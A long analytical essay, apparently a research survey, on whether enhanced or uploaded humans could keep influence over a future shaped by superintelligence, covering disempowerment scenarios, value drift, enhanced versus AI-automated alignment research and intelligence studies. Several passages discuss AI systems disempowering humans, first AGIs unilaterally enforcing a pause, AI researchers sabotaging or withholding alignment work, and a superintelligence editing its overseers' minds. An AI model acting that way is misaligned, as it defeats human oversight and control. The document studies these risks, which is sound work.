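Uploaded people who are outclassed at first might not stay outclassed. Ord thinks that reaching humanity's full potential would probably transform people "into something beyond the humanity of today". *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, quotes him but says the result would not be "us" in the strictest sense. Even so, if human minds can keep growing, the first uploads' inferiority is weak evidence of how much influence they might have a thousand years later.

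In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov thinks the likely result of building AGI soon is that humanity survives in comfort with a tiny share of the universe's resources. A mature superintelligence would have no practical use for people, so it would have no reason to mistreat them as a by-product of using them, the way farmers mistreat animals. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take very little of its resources, so even a weak regard for humans, left over from training on human writing, might be enough. But the amount of matter people have limits how much computation they can run, so with very little matter they could have excellent lives and still be unable to grow to the level of the systems in charge.

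Nesov's view weakens Shulman's argument from growth rates. Nesov expects superintelligence to reach technological maturity, where there is hardly anything left to invent, long before it has settled the reachable universe. After that, its technology would barely improve, so starting late would no longer matter much for people who had the methods and materials. Their main obstacle would be their share of resources.

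Humanity's share of the reachable universe could vary enormously. Nesov counts about four billion galaxies within reach. In an interview that MichaelA reproduces, MacAskill suggested that ten billion living people could divide the universe equally and then trade. He guessed that each person would get a thousand galaxies. On Nesov's count, each would get less than half a galaxy, or about 40 billion stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. If humanity were confined to one star, it would have about one in 400 billion billion of the reachable stars.

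This route is weak because someone else already controls the physical resources. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the outcome it describes is delicate, because systems that cared slightly less about people would let them die out, and systems that cared slightly more would share power. Another commenter cited Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire. For a superintelligence building collectors all around the Sun, leaving enough light for the Earth would be like a billionaire giving up a couple of dollars, and most people never receive those dollars. Others replied that humans do spend money on saving endangered species. None of this shows how wide the range between letting people die out and sharing power is, so "baseline" seems too confident a word for an outcome that has to fall within it.

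Nesov thinks people would win or lose a larger share during the transition, while AI systems still lacked an overwhelming advantage. This period might last longer than most people expect, because the first AGIs could worry that their successors would not share their aims and enforce a pause on superintelligence, perhaps for decades. A commenter found this unlikely and expected any real AGI to favour faster progress. If such a pause happened, people could use it to enhance themselves and bargain for room to grow.

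### Losing economic and political weight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. Economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states depend on their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that let them steer the economy through what they buy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it depends little on them. If security forces are automated, there may be nobody who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as soldiers and police officers can now.

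Trying to fix one part of the system can weaken another. If the state distributes AI wealth to everyone, people regain an income but become dependent on a government that doesn't need them. In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

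Enhancement would slow people's loss of economic influence, but it probably couldn't reverse it. If the cost of having AI do a job halved every year, an enhancement that tripled a worker's output would keep her worth hiring for another 19 months. Uploads could do better because, like AI systems, they can be copied. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which uploads run an economy too fast for anyone else to compete in, and competition fills it mostly with short-lived copies of a few very productive people. Uploading would then preserve the economic influence of those few people and take it from everyone else. If superintelligence also existed, even their copies would face superior competitors.

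Enhancement may be more useful for protecting rules that keep people involved. Kulveit and colleagues consider laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps because firms and states have more reason to evade a rule the more they lose by following it. Enhanced overseers would reduce that loss by working faster. A review that takes a human panel a week would take about 17 hours if the panel's members were uploads running at ten times normal speed. That is still slow for a machine, but fewer firms would gain enough from breaking the law to take the risk.

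The same paper proposes AI delegates, which would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. An upload would be a more faithful delegate at first, because she would start with the person's own values rather than an outside model of them. An AI delegate would probably be cheaper, and creating one wouldn't require a brain scan.

It is uncertain how much time people have to use any of this. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If failing institutions cut off investment or the supply of chips, the process might stall, and people might recover some influence without being enhanced. A state that already had automated security forces would be harder to win back.

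### Chalmers's four options

David Chalmers lists four options for people in a world with superintelligent systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines interact little, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. People might govern themselves in isolation, but Chalmers compares this to a country shutting out foreign culture and technology. Inferiority means sharing a world with systems that think enormously faster. He doubts that this would work and thinks it would greatly reduce the significance of human lives, though it would be more attractive if the systems cared above all about human happiness.

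Chalmers prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thinks that matching the speed and capacity of machines would probably mean giving up the biological brain in the long run. People could replace it gradually or upload it and then enhance the result. He also describes delayed uploading, where someone stores a scan to activate later, and reconstructive uploading, where someone rebuilds a mind from records. These methods could in principle extend integration to people who died before the technology was ready.

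This is incomplete as an argument about influence, because Chalmers judges the options mainly by what is good for the people concerned. People would rather be peers than inferiors, but that doesn't make it likely that anyone will offer them the chance. Chalmers suggests that AI systems might enhance humans because their makers designed them to value doing so. In that case the influence is the makers', and the enhanced people benefit from a decision the makers took earlier.

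Even if enhanced or uploaded people matched artificial minds in ability, they could still be outvoted, outbid or ignored. A few billion of them among trillions of artificial minds might have little say unless the law reserved them a share of power. Enhancement would let them argue for that share, but would not guarantee it.

### Value drift

Enhancement may also cause value drift, a change in what a person cares about that she did not endorse beforehand. The purpose of late enhancement is to let human wishes keep affecting what happens. Giving an enhanced person power doesn't achieve this if she no longer has those wishes.

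People who take part in a long reflection hope that good arguments will change their views, so changes of that kind aren't drift. A change caused by altering the brain's reward circuits is different, because the person might have rejected it had she heard it described first. If the alteration is large, she may be unable to judge it in advance. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, says that people considering radical enhancement face the challenge of how even to think about the choice.

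Upgrading in small steps makes each choice easier but doesn't remove the problem. If every upgrade preserved 99 per cent of what a person cares about, a hundred upgrades would leave about 37 per cent and three hundred would leave about 5 per cent. This is only an illustration, since values can't be counted this way, but it shows how someone could approve every step and still end up with values she would never have agreed to. An upload could guard against this by keeping a backup of her earlier self and occasionally running it to ask its opinion. She would then have to decide whether to give an earlier, less able mind a veto.

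The problem grows with the length of life. In the post *What life will be like for humans if aligned ASI is created*, james oofou (2025) considers a person who might live for undecillions of years (an undecillion is 1 followed by 36 zeros). He argues that after even a small fraction of that time, she would have forgotten her original life and become a stranger to the person who chose uploading. He proposes that the superintelligence give her a larger memory, a more rigid personality and a world more closely tied to her past.

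The remedy would suit someone who mainly wanted to remain herself, but it would be a poor choice for someone who was supposed to help govern. A rigid personality would make her worse at learning from a long reflection. The system would also be editing the minds of the people meant to supervise it. Shulman's warning against letting a distrusted AI write to human brains applies even to a fairly trustworthy one in this case, since nobody could easily tell whether her later approval of its decisions was her own.

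### Unequal access and the policing of uploads

*3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post, disputes the idea that uploads would be safe because they began as humans. Having human desires doesn't make someone care about other people's. The post's main example is Joseph Stalin. If he uploaded and improved himself more than other uploads did, most of them would be at his mercy. Whoever uploaded early and improved fastest could end up controlling everything. A dictator would also find surveillance, torture and mind control much easier in a virtual world.

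Even without a tyrant, the benefits would be unequal. Early users would have more time to earn money, copy themselves and pay for the next upgrade. Uploads who could not afford to keep upgrading would face Sparrow's enhanced rat race again. *3. Uploading* proposes that an original person and all her copies should share one vote, to prevent people from multiplying their political power. A researcher with a hundred copies would still have a hundred times the labour of her neighbour.

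*3. Uploading* argues that a high-technology society has to treat people fairly because a few disaffected experts could do great damage. A commenter doubted that this would protect uploads, since the operator of the hardware can switch troublemakers off or copy them less often. An upload may therefore have less bargaining power than a biological worker, even if she is more productive. If she goes on strike, the operator can pause her and start an earlier copy that doesn't know about the dispute.

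The post concludes that enhanced uploads would need a smarter system to police them, and proposes a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Uploads might also have to give up mental privacy, accept changes that made them more considerate, or do without some powers. On this view, uploading cannot solve the alignment problem, because people have to solve alignment before they can make uploading safe.

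The post gives good reasons to expect conflict, but none for the factor of two. Police officers can catch criminals smarter than themselves because they have numbers, records and the cooperation of the public. A society of uploads could also limit how fast any member ran or how often she upgraded. These methods work best when members are roughly equal, and they could fail once one mind was far ahead. A more capable police system may then be necessary.

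Such a system would limit what uploads could do, but they could still have influence, just as citizens who live under police do if they help write the law. Their influence would depend mostly on who can change the rules the system enforces. If uploads and other people can change them, the system protects their influence from the strongest among them. If only the system can change the rules, it determines how much influence everyone else has.

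### Which routes need the superintelligence's consent

If one superintelligence dominates, most of these routes need its consent. A long reflection can last only if the system keeps people safe and leaves the stars alone while they think. Growth requires matter that the system controls. For integration, the system would have to provide hardware and probably neuroscience, and policed uploads depend on it to enforce the law fairly. People who are already enhanced can understand a proposal without the system's permission, but their understanding affects the outcome only if the system waits for their approval.

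The makers of a superintelligence can secure some of its consent to human influence in advance by designing it to postpone irreversible acts and accept human vetoes. If they do, people enhanced later will have real decisions to make. Enhancement may improve those decisions, but people will be able to make them because of the original design.

If there are several rival AI systems, an uploaded person needs only one system or government to host her, and she can look for another if the first refuses. People who still control land, factories or armed forces can also bargain for a share of resources, though their bargaining position weakens as AI replaces the workers and soldiers they rely on.

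Some ways to gain influence do not require a superintelligence's consent because people can use them before one exists. People can enhance themselves with existing methods, write laws that do not make a person's rights depend on her usefulness, and sign agreements that divide power and resources. During a pause enforced by AGIs, the AGIs would have to tolerate these steps. Most opportunities to resist gradual disempowerment also come before superintelligence, because people can still use votes, taxes and strikes while governments and firms need their work.

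## The argument for enhancing people before superintelligence

People enhanced before superintelligence would need only other people's consent to act, and the largest decisions would not yet have been made. The best-known proposal for using that advantage is Yudkowsky and Soares's, which is to have enhanced researchers solve technical alignment. Their argument, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from a claim about the limits of today's researchers.

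### Telling a real solution from an apparent one

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is probably solvable, but they worry that people are nowhere near solving it and that, at present levels of ability, a researcher's belief that she has a solution is poor evidence that she has one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do it, as nuclear physicists now do, should feel different from merely thinking one knows, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference.

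Science usually progresses despite this weakness because experiments eventually correct people who are wrong. An alchemist's failed recipe did little harm to anyone else, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Researchers would therefore have to reach the right answer from little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity long before clocks on satellites showed the effects he predicted.

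Few people can do this. Yudkowsky and Soares hope researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, or looking only for evidence that suited them, and would correct for it. They would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident, so a plan they expected to work would work. This is the least supported step in the argument. Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that never succeeded, so great ability doesn't guarantee good calibration.

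The proposal also relies on enhanced people keeping ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because the researchers would have much the same brains and emotions as other people. The enhancement would be modest compared with superintelligence, so nobody would have to stay sane while growing into a mind millions of times larger. The researchers would only need to be able to design such a mind deliberately, whereas AI companies now grow their systems by training and don't understand the result.

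Because this work would take years or decades, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence first, which would leave time for enhancement. They insist on this order even if AI systems less capable than people supply the medical technology. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports a similar change of priorities. The institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development "for a very long time".

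The proposal is therefore a plan for what to do during a halt in AI development, and it offers no way to bring one about. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway. They also say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and they want other approaches explored alongside it.

### Enhanced researchers or AI researchers

The main alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that could safely do all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. Once it existed, alignment research could run at the speed and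 scale of machines.

Carlsmith turns to "enhanced human labor" in case this fails. It could fail because people aren't clever enough to build an alignment MVP, or because even a great deal of research at the level of top human experts isn't enough to solve alignment. Enhanced people might then do better research while keeping human values by default. To get both from an AI, its makers would first need some success at giving it human values.

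The choice between the two depends heavily on who can check the work. In much capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, evaluators only have to see whether a score went up. In ordinary science, they can repeat an experiment or verify a proof. Some alignment research allows neither kind of check, so evaluators have to judge it by reasoning about it, as they do with philosophy. One reason, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its honesty, and then judge how well that predicts what it would do. The paper argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on such tasks.

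A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that AI developers can ultimately check their progress against revenue or chip production and try again after a failure, while alignment researchers can do neither. The AI systems doing the research might also sabotage it or withhold good work they could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't tell whether its solution was safe. Carlsmith would start with the parts of the research that people can check. AI systems would do a huge amount of experimental work on detecting sabotage and evaluating research, and people would use the results to automate the rest. He thinks this has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways.

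The two plans could complement each other. If human judgment is the weak point of automated research, enhancing the people who judge the results would help even if AI did nearly all the research. Supporters of enhancement also need to explain why enhanced people would succeed where a vast amount of expert-level AI research had failed. The same weak point would provide an answer, because a few people who can tell a real solution from an apparent one may be more useful than a million researchers who can't.

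Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to rely on it. Biological methods take a long time to develop, and the people they produce still work at human speed. Uploading is the only form of enhancement he knows of that avoids biological limits on speed and numbers, and he expects that most ways of getting it in time would also require AI developers to hold back. In *AI for AI safety*, another essay in the series, he suggests using AI to help develop enhancement. That could make it arrive sooner, but only if the AI doing the work were safe to use.

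### The reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI. He has written a wide-ranging case for early enhancement and a separate list of reasons against it. One of his arguments for it uses the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord devised this test in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one.

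They cite a survey of electricity customers in California in which most people preferred the service they already had, whether or not it was reliable. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and the survey offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the more reliable service.

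Under the reversal test, anyone who thinks that raising intelligence would be bad must say whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is about the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence. *Reversal test*, a LessWrong entry, quotes Bostrom and Ord's conclusion that such people must give a good reason for their view, and their admission that in many cases a good reason exists. A later paper, *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised.

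Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce that risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding it, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. He says this argument isn't really a proof.

His first step is open to doubt. Someone who fears AI because clever people are building it can consistently answer that a less intelligent humanity would be safer, since it would take longer to build a superintelligence. The test doesn't work against someone who accepts that. His own list of objections, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, includes another answer, which is that laws and institutions have adapted to people's current abilities, so a rapid change could disrupt them even if there is nothing ideal about the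 current level.

The test supports small gains in intelligence better than it supports the strong enhancement that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. If the risk were lowest at an average IQ of 110, for example, raising the average from 100 to 105 would help, but raising it to 150 might do harm.

### More ideas and weaker motives

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material that melts down than one that supplies usable power, and easier to make an AI that does great damage than one that benefits people.

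Someone who wants a powerful AI and doesn't care about safety can keep trying until one works, but someone who needs the first such system to be safe can't learn by failing and has to rely on theory. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra brainpower should help careful people more than careless ones. This is a reason to think alignment needs more brainpower, but even when a problem needs a great deal of talent, adding more can produce little progress.

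He also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. AGI's supporters promise cures, longer lives and cheap energy. If millions of human geniuses were already supplying these things, people would have less reason to risk building it. In *New cause area*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhancement could help just by showing that humanity doesn't need to take that risk. One commenter replied that developers pursue AGI because they think they can build it and expect it to be cheaper than clever people and available much sooner. Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain about this.

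The commenter is probably right about companies. A firm that hopes to sell AI labour that can work around the clock won't give up because it can hire more intelligent people. Voters and legislators might be easier to persuade, since they want the cures and don't particularly mind whether AI produces them. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that enhancement might also make AI developers hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and that a government might speed up its AI programme if a rival country had enhancement and wouldn't share it.

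Finally, Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter AI researchers would recognise the danger and stop. Similarly, someone who understands exponential growth well will be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others are still calm. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings that AGI was lethal if they came from many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed than today's researchers. He accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. In his later list, he points out that talented people still go into AI research although warnings about it are now widespread.

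### When alignment and capabilities research both speed up

The most serious objection on Benson-Tilsen's list, which he wrote as an exercise in doubting his own view, is that enhanced people would also work on making AI more powerful. If enhancement sped up capabilities and alignment research equally, it wouldn't change which finished first. Suppose, with invented figures, that capabilities research would produce superintelligence in 20 years at its present speed, and that alignment research would take 30. If enhancement immediately made both 50% faster, superintelligence would arrive in 13.3 years and alignment research would finish in 20, which shortens the gap from 10 years to 6.7.

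| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of alignment research | Years to superintelligence | Years to alignment | First to finish |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | None | 20 | 30 | Superintelligence |
| 50% | 50% | 13.3 | 20 | Superintelligence |
| 100% | 50% | 10 | 20 | Superintelligence |
| 50% | 100% | 13.3 | 15 | Superintelligence |
| 50% | 150% | 13.3 | 12 | Alignment |
| 20% | 100% | 16.7 | 15 | Alignment |

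With these figures, alignment research has 1.5 times as much work left as capabilities research, so its speed must rise by a factor more than 1.5 times as large as the factor for capabilities. If enhancement makes capabilities research 1.5 times as fast, alignment research must become more than 2.25 times as fast. The required ratio grows if enhancement arrives later. If it starts to have an effect in year 10, capabilities research has 10 years of work left and alignment research has 20, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, and in year 15 it is 3.

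An equal speed-up could even do harm, because superintelligence would arrive almost seven years earlier and other preparations might not speed up to match. *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects treaties and public opinion to gain less from enhancement, because they depend on patient explanation and time for people to absorb it, and because most adults alive now would get little enhancement. It adds that an aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger would probably need advances in capabilities too. In that case, alignment research couldn't finish until capabilities research was mostly complete.

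Benson-Tilsen lists several reasons to expect capabilities research to gain more from enhancement than alignment research does. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments on existing systems, combine one new idea with many others, and divide the work among large numbers of people. Many of the important problems in alignment may appear only in AGIs that nobody has built yet. Progress in alignment often means finding out why a whole class of solutions fails, and researchers have to understand most of those failures before they can look in the right place. Alignment may also demand more patience and humility, which IQ measures poorly.

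If he is right, a method that produced a few hundred people of exceptional ability would do more for alignment than one that gave five points to millions of children. The second method would mostly help capabilities research, which can use many moderately clever people.

The effect also depends on which kind of AI research is closest to success. *HIA and X-risk part 2* separates "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in expensive data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Enhancement would help Blue research the most because it depends on difficult ideas, and would speed up Red research less directly because that depends more on money and computers. Blue research is also hard to regulate, since people can do it on ordinary computers.

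This makes the objection stronger for any enhancement that takes decades to develop. If Red research reaches superintelligence soon, the enhancement will arrive too late to speed anything up. If there is no superintelligence after several decades, then either Red research has failed or governments have stopped it, and Blue research is the main danger left. Slow enhancement would therefore matter mostly in futures where it speeds up the most worrying kind of research.

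Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this problem by insisting on a halt. They also believe that unenhanced researchers may never solve alignment, however much time they have. Suppose that enhanced researchers become available in year 30 and need another 30 years to solve alignment, finishing in year 60. Suppose also that superintelligence requires 20 years of work at today's speed, and that enhancement speeds up capabilities research by half from year 30. Without a halt, superintelligence arrives in year 20, ten years before the enhanced researchers are available. Under a leaky halt that cuts capabilities research to half speed, it arrives around year 37, which is still too early. Under a strict halt that cuts the research to a tenth of today's speed, it arrives around year 143, long after alignment is solved.

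In this example, the halt has to keep capabilities research below about 27 per cent of its normal speed. If enhancement had no effect on capabilities research, 33 per cent would be enough. The objection therefore still matters under a halt, because governments must enforce the halt more strictly. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a pause is the top priority but says that "in the long run, you still need an out". He has become pessimistic about alignment, and isn't sure whether enhanced people would help more by solving it or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

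### Regulation and wisdom

A halt lasts only as long as governments can enforce it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that there may be a threshold beyond which AI researchers can evade regulators, as people evade taxes and pirate films. Enhanced people might cross that threshold first. Officials would have trouble following their work or noticing when they lied, and arguments that persuade ordinary researchers to avoid dangerous work might not persuade enhanced ones. People who choose a controversial enhancement for themselves or their children may also be unusually willing to break other rules.

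Benson-Tilsen replies that enhancement would also strengthen the majority who want rules, provided that it is widely available. If only a few people had it, it would help them escape regulation. Wide access may eventually make regulation work, but if the enhancement is genetic, the first enhanced researchers would be in their twenties while the ministers and inspectors above them were in their fifties and unenhanced. Some rules could still be enforced, because an inspector of ordinary ability can find a large data centre from its power consumption. Rules against Blue research would be much harder to enforce.

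The list also includes the risk that enhancement could make people more capable without making them wiser. Its analogy is a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. She would do little damage if she also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous. Developers of enhancement would probably aim at IQ because it is easier to measure than judgement, which they might neglect.

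Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement is a difficult mental task, and that people need understanding even to work out good values, so more brainpower should help with wisdom too. He answers the other objections in much the same way. If society directs clever people into dangerous work, changing society is another hard problem that needs clever people. That is true, but they might do the dangerous work first. Whether people with higher IQs judge better is an empirical question. One commenter found the evidence so far discouraging, since millions of people probably have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through but expected to keep rating enhancement highly. He also saw great value in influencing other traits, for example through good parenting, and in improving the intellectual environment enhanced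 children would grow up in.

### Whether an enhanced group could seize power

A small enhanced group might also use its abilities to take control. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord listed the fear that enhanced people would oppress everyone else among the common objections to enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares call the worry about a power grab entirely reasonable, but they think it is manageable if the group starts with visibly altruistic people, raises their intelligence slowly and works inside an institution with well-designed incentives. They add that controlling such people would still be much more feasible than controlling an AI with inhuman aims.

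Human motives may offer less protection than this implies. In an earlier essay in his series, Carlsmith argues that people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because society gives individuals few chances to take over. History doesn't show that people usually decline to take over when they would probably succeed. Humans also dislike being shut down or modified at someone else's request, whereas developers might design an AI to accept it.

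A team of researchers with IQs of 180 couldn't overpower a state by themselves, but their job would be to build a superintelligence, and whoever completes one may be able to make it serve them. The temptation to do that would come at the end of the project, so years of good behaviour beforehand would reveal little about how they would respond.

Giving enhancement to everyone would make it harder for a small elite to form. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access in his list of objections because he thinks restricting enhancement to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. A critic of *New cause area* predicted that a nation that adopted genetic enhancement would look down on and mistreat neighbours that had banned it. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would differ so much in ability and background that they wouldn't form a distinct class. He also wants a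 liberal democracy to develop the technology first and make it cheap.

If access to enhancement were open, nobody could stop enhanced people from joining AI companies. A selected team is less likely to speed up capabilities research but more likely to concentrate power. Under a strict halt, open access looks safer than a selected team, since the halt already limits dangerous research. Without a halt, both are risky, and Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't expect either to succeed in time.

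Ordinary people would also have to decide whether to believe the team's claim to have solved alignment, and they couldn't check it themselves if only enhanced researchers could follow the solution. Governments could reduce this problem by supporting separate teams in rival countries, each with a strong reason to find fault with the others' designs. Equally able rivals would then be checking each design for hidden loyalty to the team that made it. This check would be weaker if all the enhanced researchers had grown up as one community because, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns, they might make the same mistakes and be slower to notice them.

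## What studies of intelligence say about judgement and cooperation

Plans to enhance people before superintelligence is built depend on more intelligent people making better decisions about AI. Nobody has yet been strongly enhanced, so the evidence comes from people who already differ in ability. It covers their achievements much more fully than their judgement.

### Achievement within the top one per cent

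The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Researchers gave the SAT, a test meant for 17-year-old university applicants, to able children of about 12 or 13. Very able and exceptional children both get nearly everything right on an ordinary school test, but the SAT can tell them apart. The researchers then followed the children for decades.

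Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, looked at 1,975 participants about 20 years after they took the test at 13. All had been in the top one per cent, but those with higher scores were more likely to have doctorates, high incomes, patents and tenure at leading universities. Education doesn't fully account for this. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree, and within each group those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

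The most extreme group is 320 people who scored at a level reached by about one child in 10,000. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) found that 44 per cent of them had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about a quarter of the study's earlier, less selective cohorts and one or two per cent of Americans generally. In a separate sample of 259 equally able children from a Duke University programme, the figure was similar, at 37 per cent. On a normal curve, the cut-offs for the top one per cent and the top hundredth of one per cent are about 20 IQ points apart, so differences in ability seem to matter well above the level where some psychologists once thought they stopped mattering.

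These are correlations, and the most able children may also have had more ambitious families, better teaching or more interest in the work. The outcomes are also a poor guide to judgement, because a patent counts as a success in these data whether it is for a safeguard or for a more efficient way to train dangerous AI systems.

The study also can't show what happens beyond the range it covers. Adding 40 IQ points to someone who is already one in 10,000 would produce a person with almost no precedent, and a relationship found at IQs up to 155 may flatten or reverse at 195. *HIA and X-risk part 2* concedes that nobody understands the extremes of mental performance. Even within the range, someone raised to 155 by a new technology may differ from someone born with that level of ability, because the technology may raise test scores without also raising whatever usually comes with them.

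### Cooperation in groups sorted by test score

Experiments can get closer to cause and effect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test and had them play games for money two days later. In the main sessions, they grouped higher scorers together and lower scorers together, without telling anyone why. Across all versions, 792 people took part and earned about £20 each.

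The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 48 points, and if both defect, each gets 25. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 50 and leaves the other with 12. After every round there is a 75 per cent chance that the same pair plays again, so a pair plays three more rounds on average. A player who defects against a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points now but, if the partner never cooperates again, loses 23 points in each later round, or about 69 in all.

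Both groups started with similar rates of cooperation. The rates diverged after about 20 rounds, and eventually the higher scorers cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 per cent. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to small lapses. After a round in which both players had cooperated, lower scorers were slightly more likely to defect, even when the strategy they seemed to be following didn't call for it. Each lapse provoked retaliation, and the damage accumulated.

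The gap depended on the rules of the game. In "Compromise", both players can settle for 48 points or one can take 52. In the stag hunt, both do best by choosing the same risky option, and in the battle of the sexes, they do best by taking turns getting the larger prize.

| Game | Immediate effect of breaking a working arrangement | Chance of another round | Long-run difference between the groups |
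|---|---|---:|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gains 2 points | 75% | Higher scorers cooperated about twice as often |
| Compromise | Gains 4 points | 75% | Higher scorers compromised more often |
| Stag hunt | Loses 23 points | 75% | None |
| Battle of the sexes | Loses the round's whole payoff | 75% | Similar payoffs, though higher scorers took turns more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gains 2 points | 50% | Little, with low cooperation in both groups except in one high-scoring session |

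Higher scorers were better at resisting a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later. This is encouraging for advocates of enhancement, because a company that cuts back on safety to get ahead of its rivals is taking such a gain.

The last row is less encouraging. With a 50 per cent chance of continuing, a pair can expect only one more round, so there is less time to recover from trusting the wrong partner. If every player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects, the experiment's payoffs make it worth starting with cooperation in the longer game when the partner has more than about a 16 per cent chance of doing the same. In the shorter game, the threshold is 38 per cent. The higher scorers responded to that change, which suggests that they were good at pursuing their own interests and had no general inclination to cooperate. The winner of a race to superintelligence might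 never need the losers' cooperation again, so the race may resemble the shorter game, or a game with no next round, and intelligent competitors could see this and defect.

Some sessions mixed higher and lower scorers. Cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring sessions than in these mixed ones, and each player earned about 3.5 fewer points a round. The high-scoring sessions did no better than the mixed ones. The higher scorers did not exploit the others and seem to have taught them, partly by punishing defection more reliably. If this held in society, enhancing some people could improve cooperation among everyone.

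Knowing who is cleverer may affect how people cooperate. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players information about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted partners of lower ability less. In one version of the battle of the sexes, higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred. An enhanced negotiator and an unenhanced minister would probably know which of them was enhanced, so these results may be a better guide to their dealings than the original experiment.

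Personality had some effect too. Groups of more agreeable people cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the advantage faded. Groups of more conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperation exposes a player to betrayal. An enhancement programme that chose conscientious people might therefore end up with a team that finds it harder to trust its rivals.

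The experiment changed who participants played with, not their intelligence, and the two groups could still have differed in ways nobody measured. Even the lower scorers were students at a selective university. Participants played for small sums and could see every move their partners made, whereas governments can observe each other's AI programmes much less well.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test judgement more directly because forecasts can be checked against what happened. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as a government falling by a given date. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) studied 743 of these volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years.

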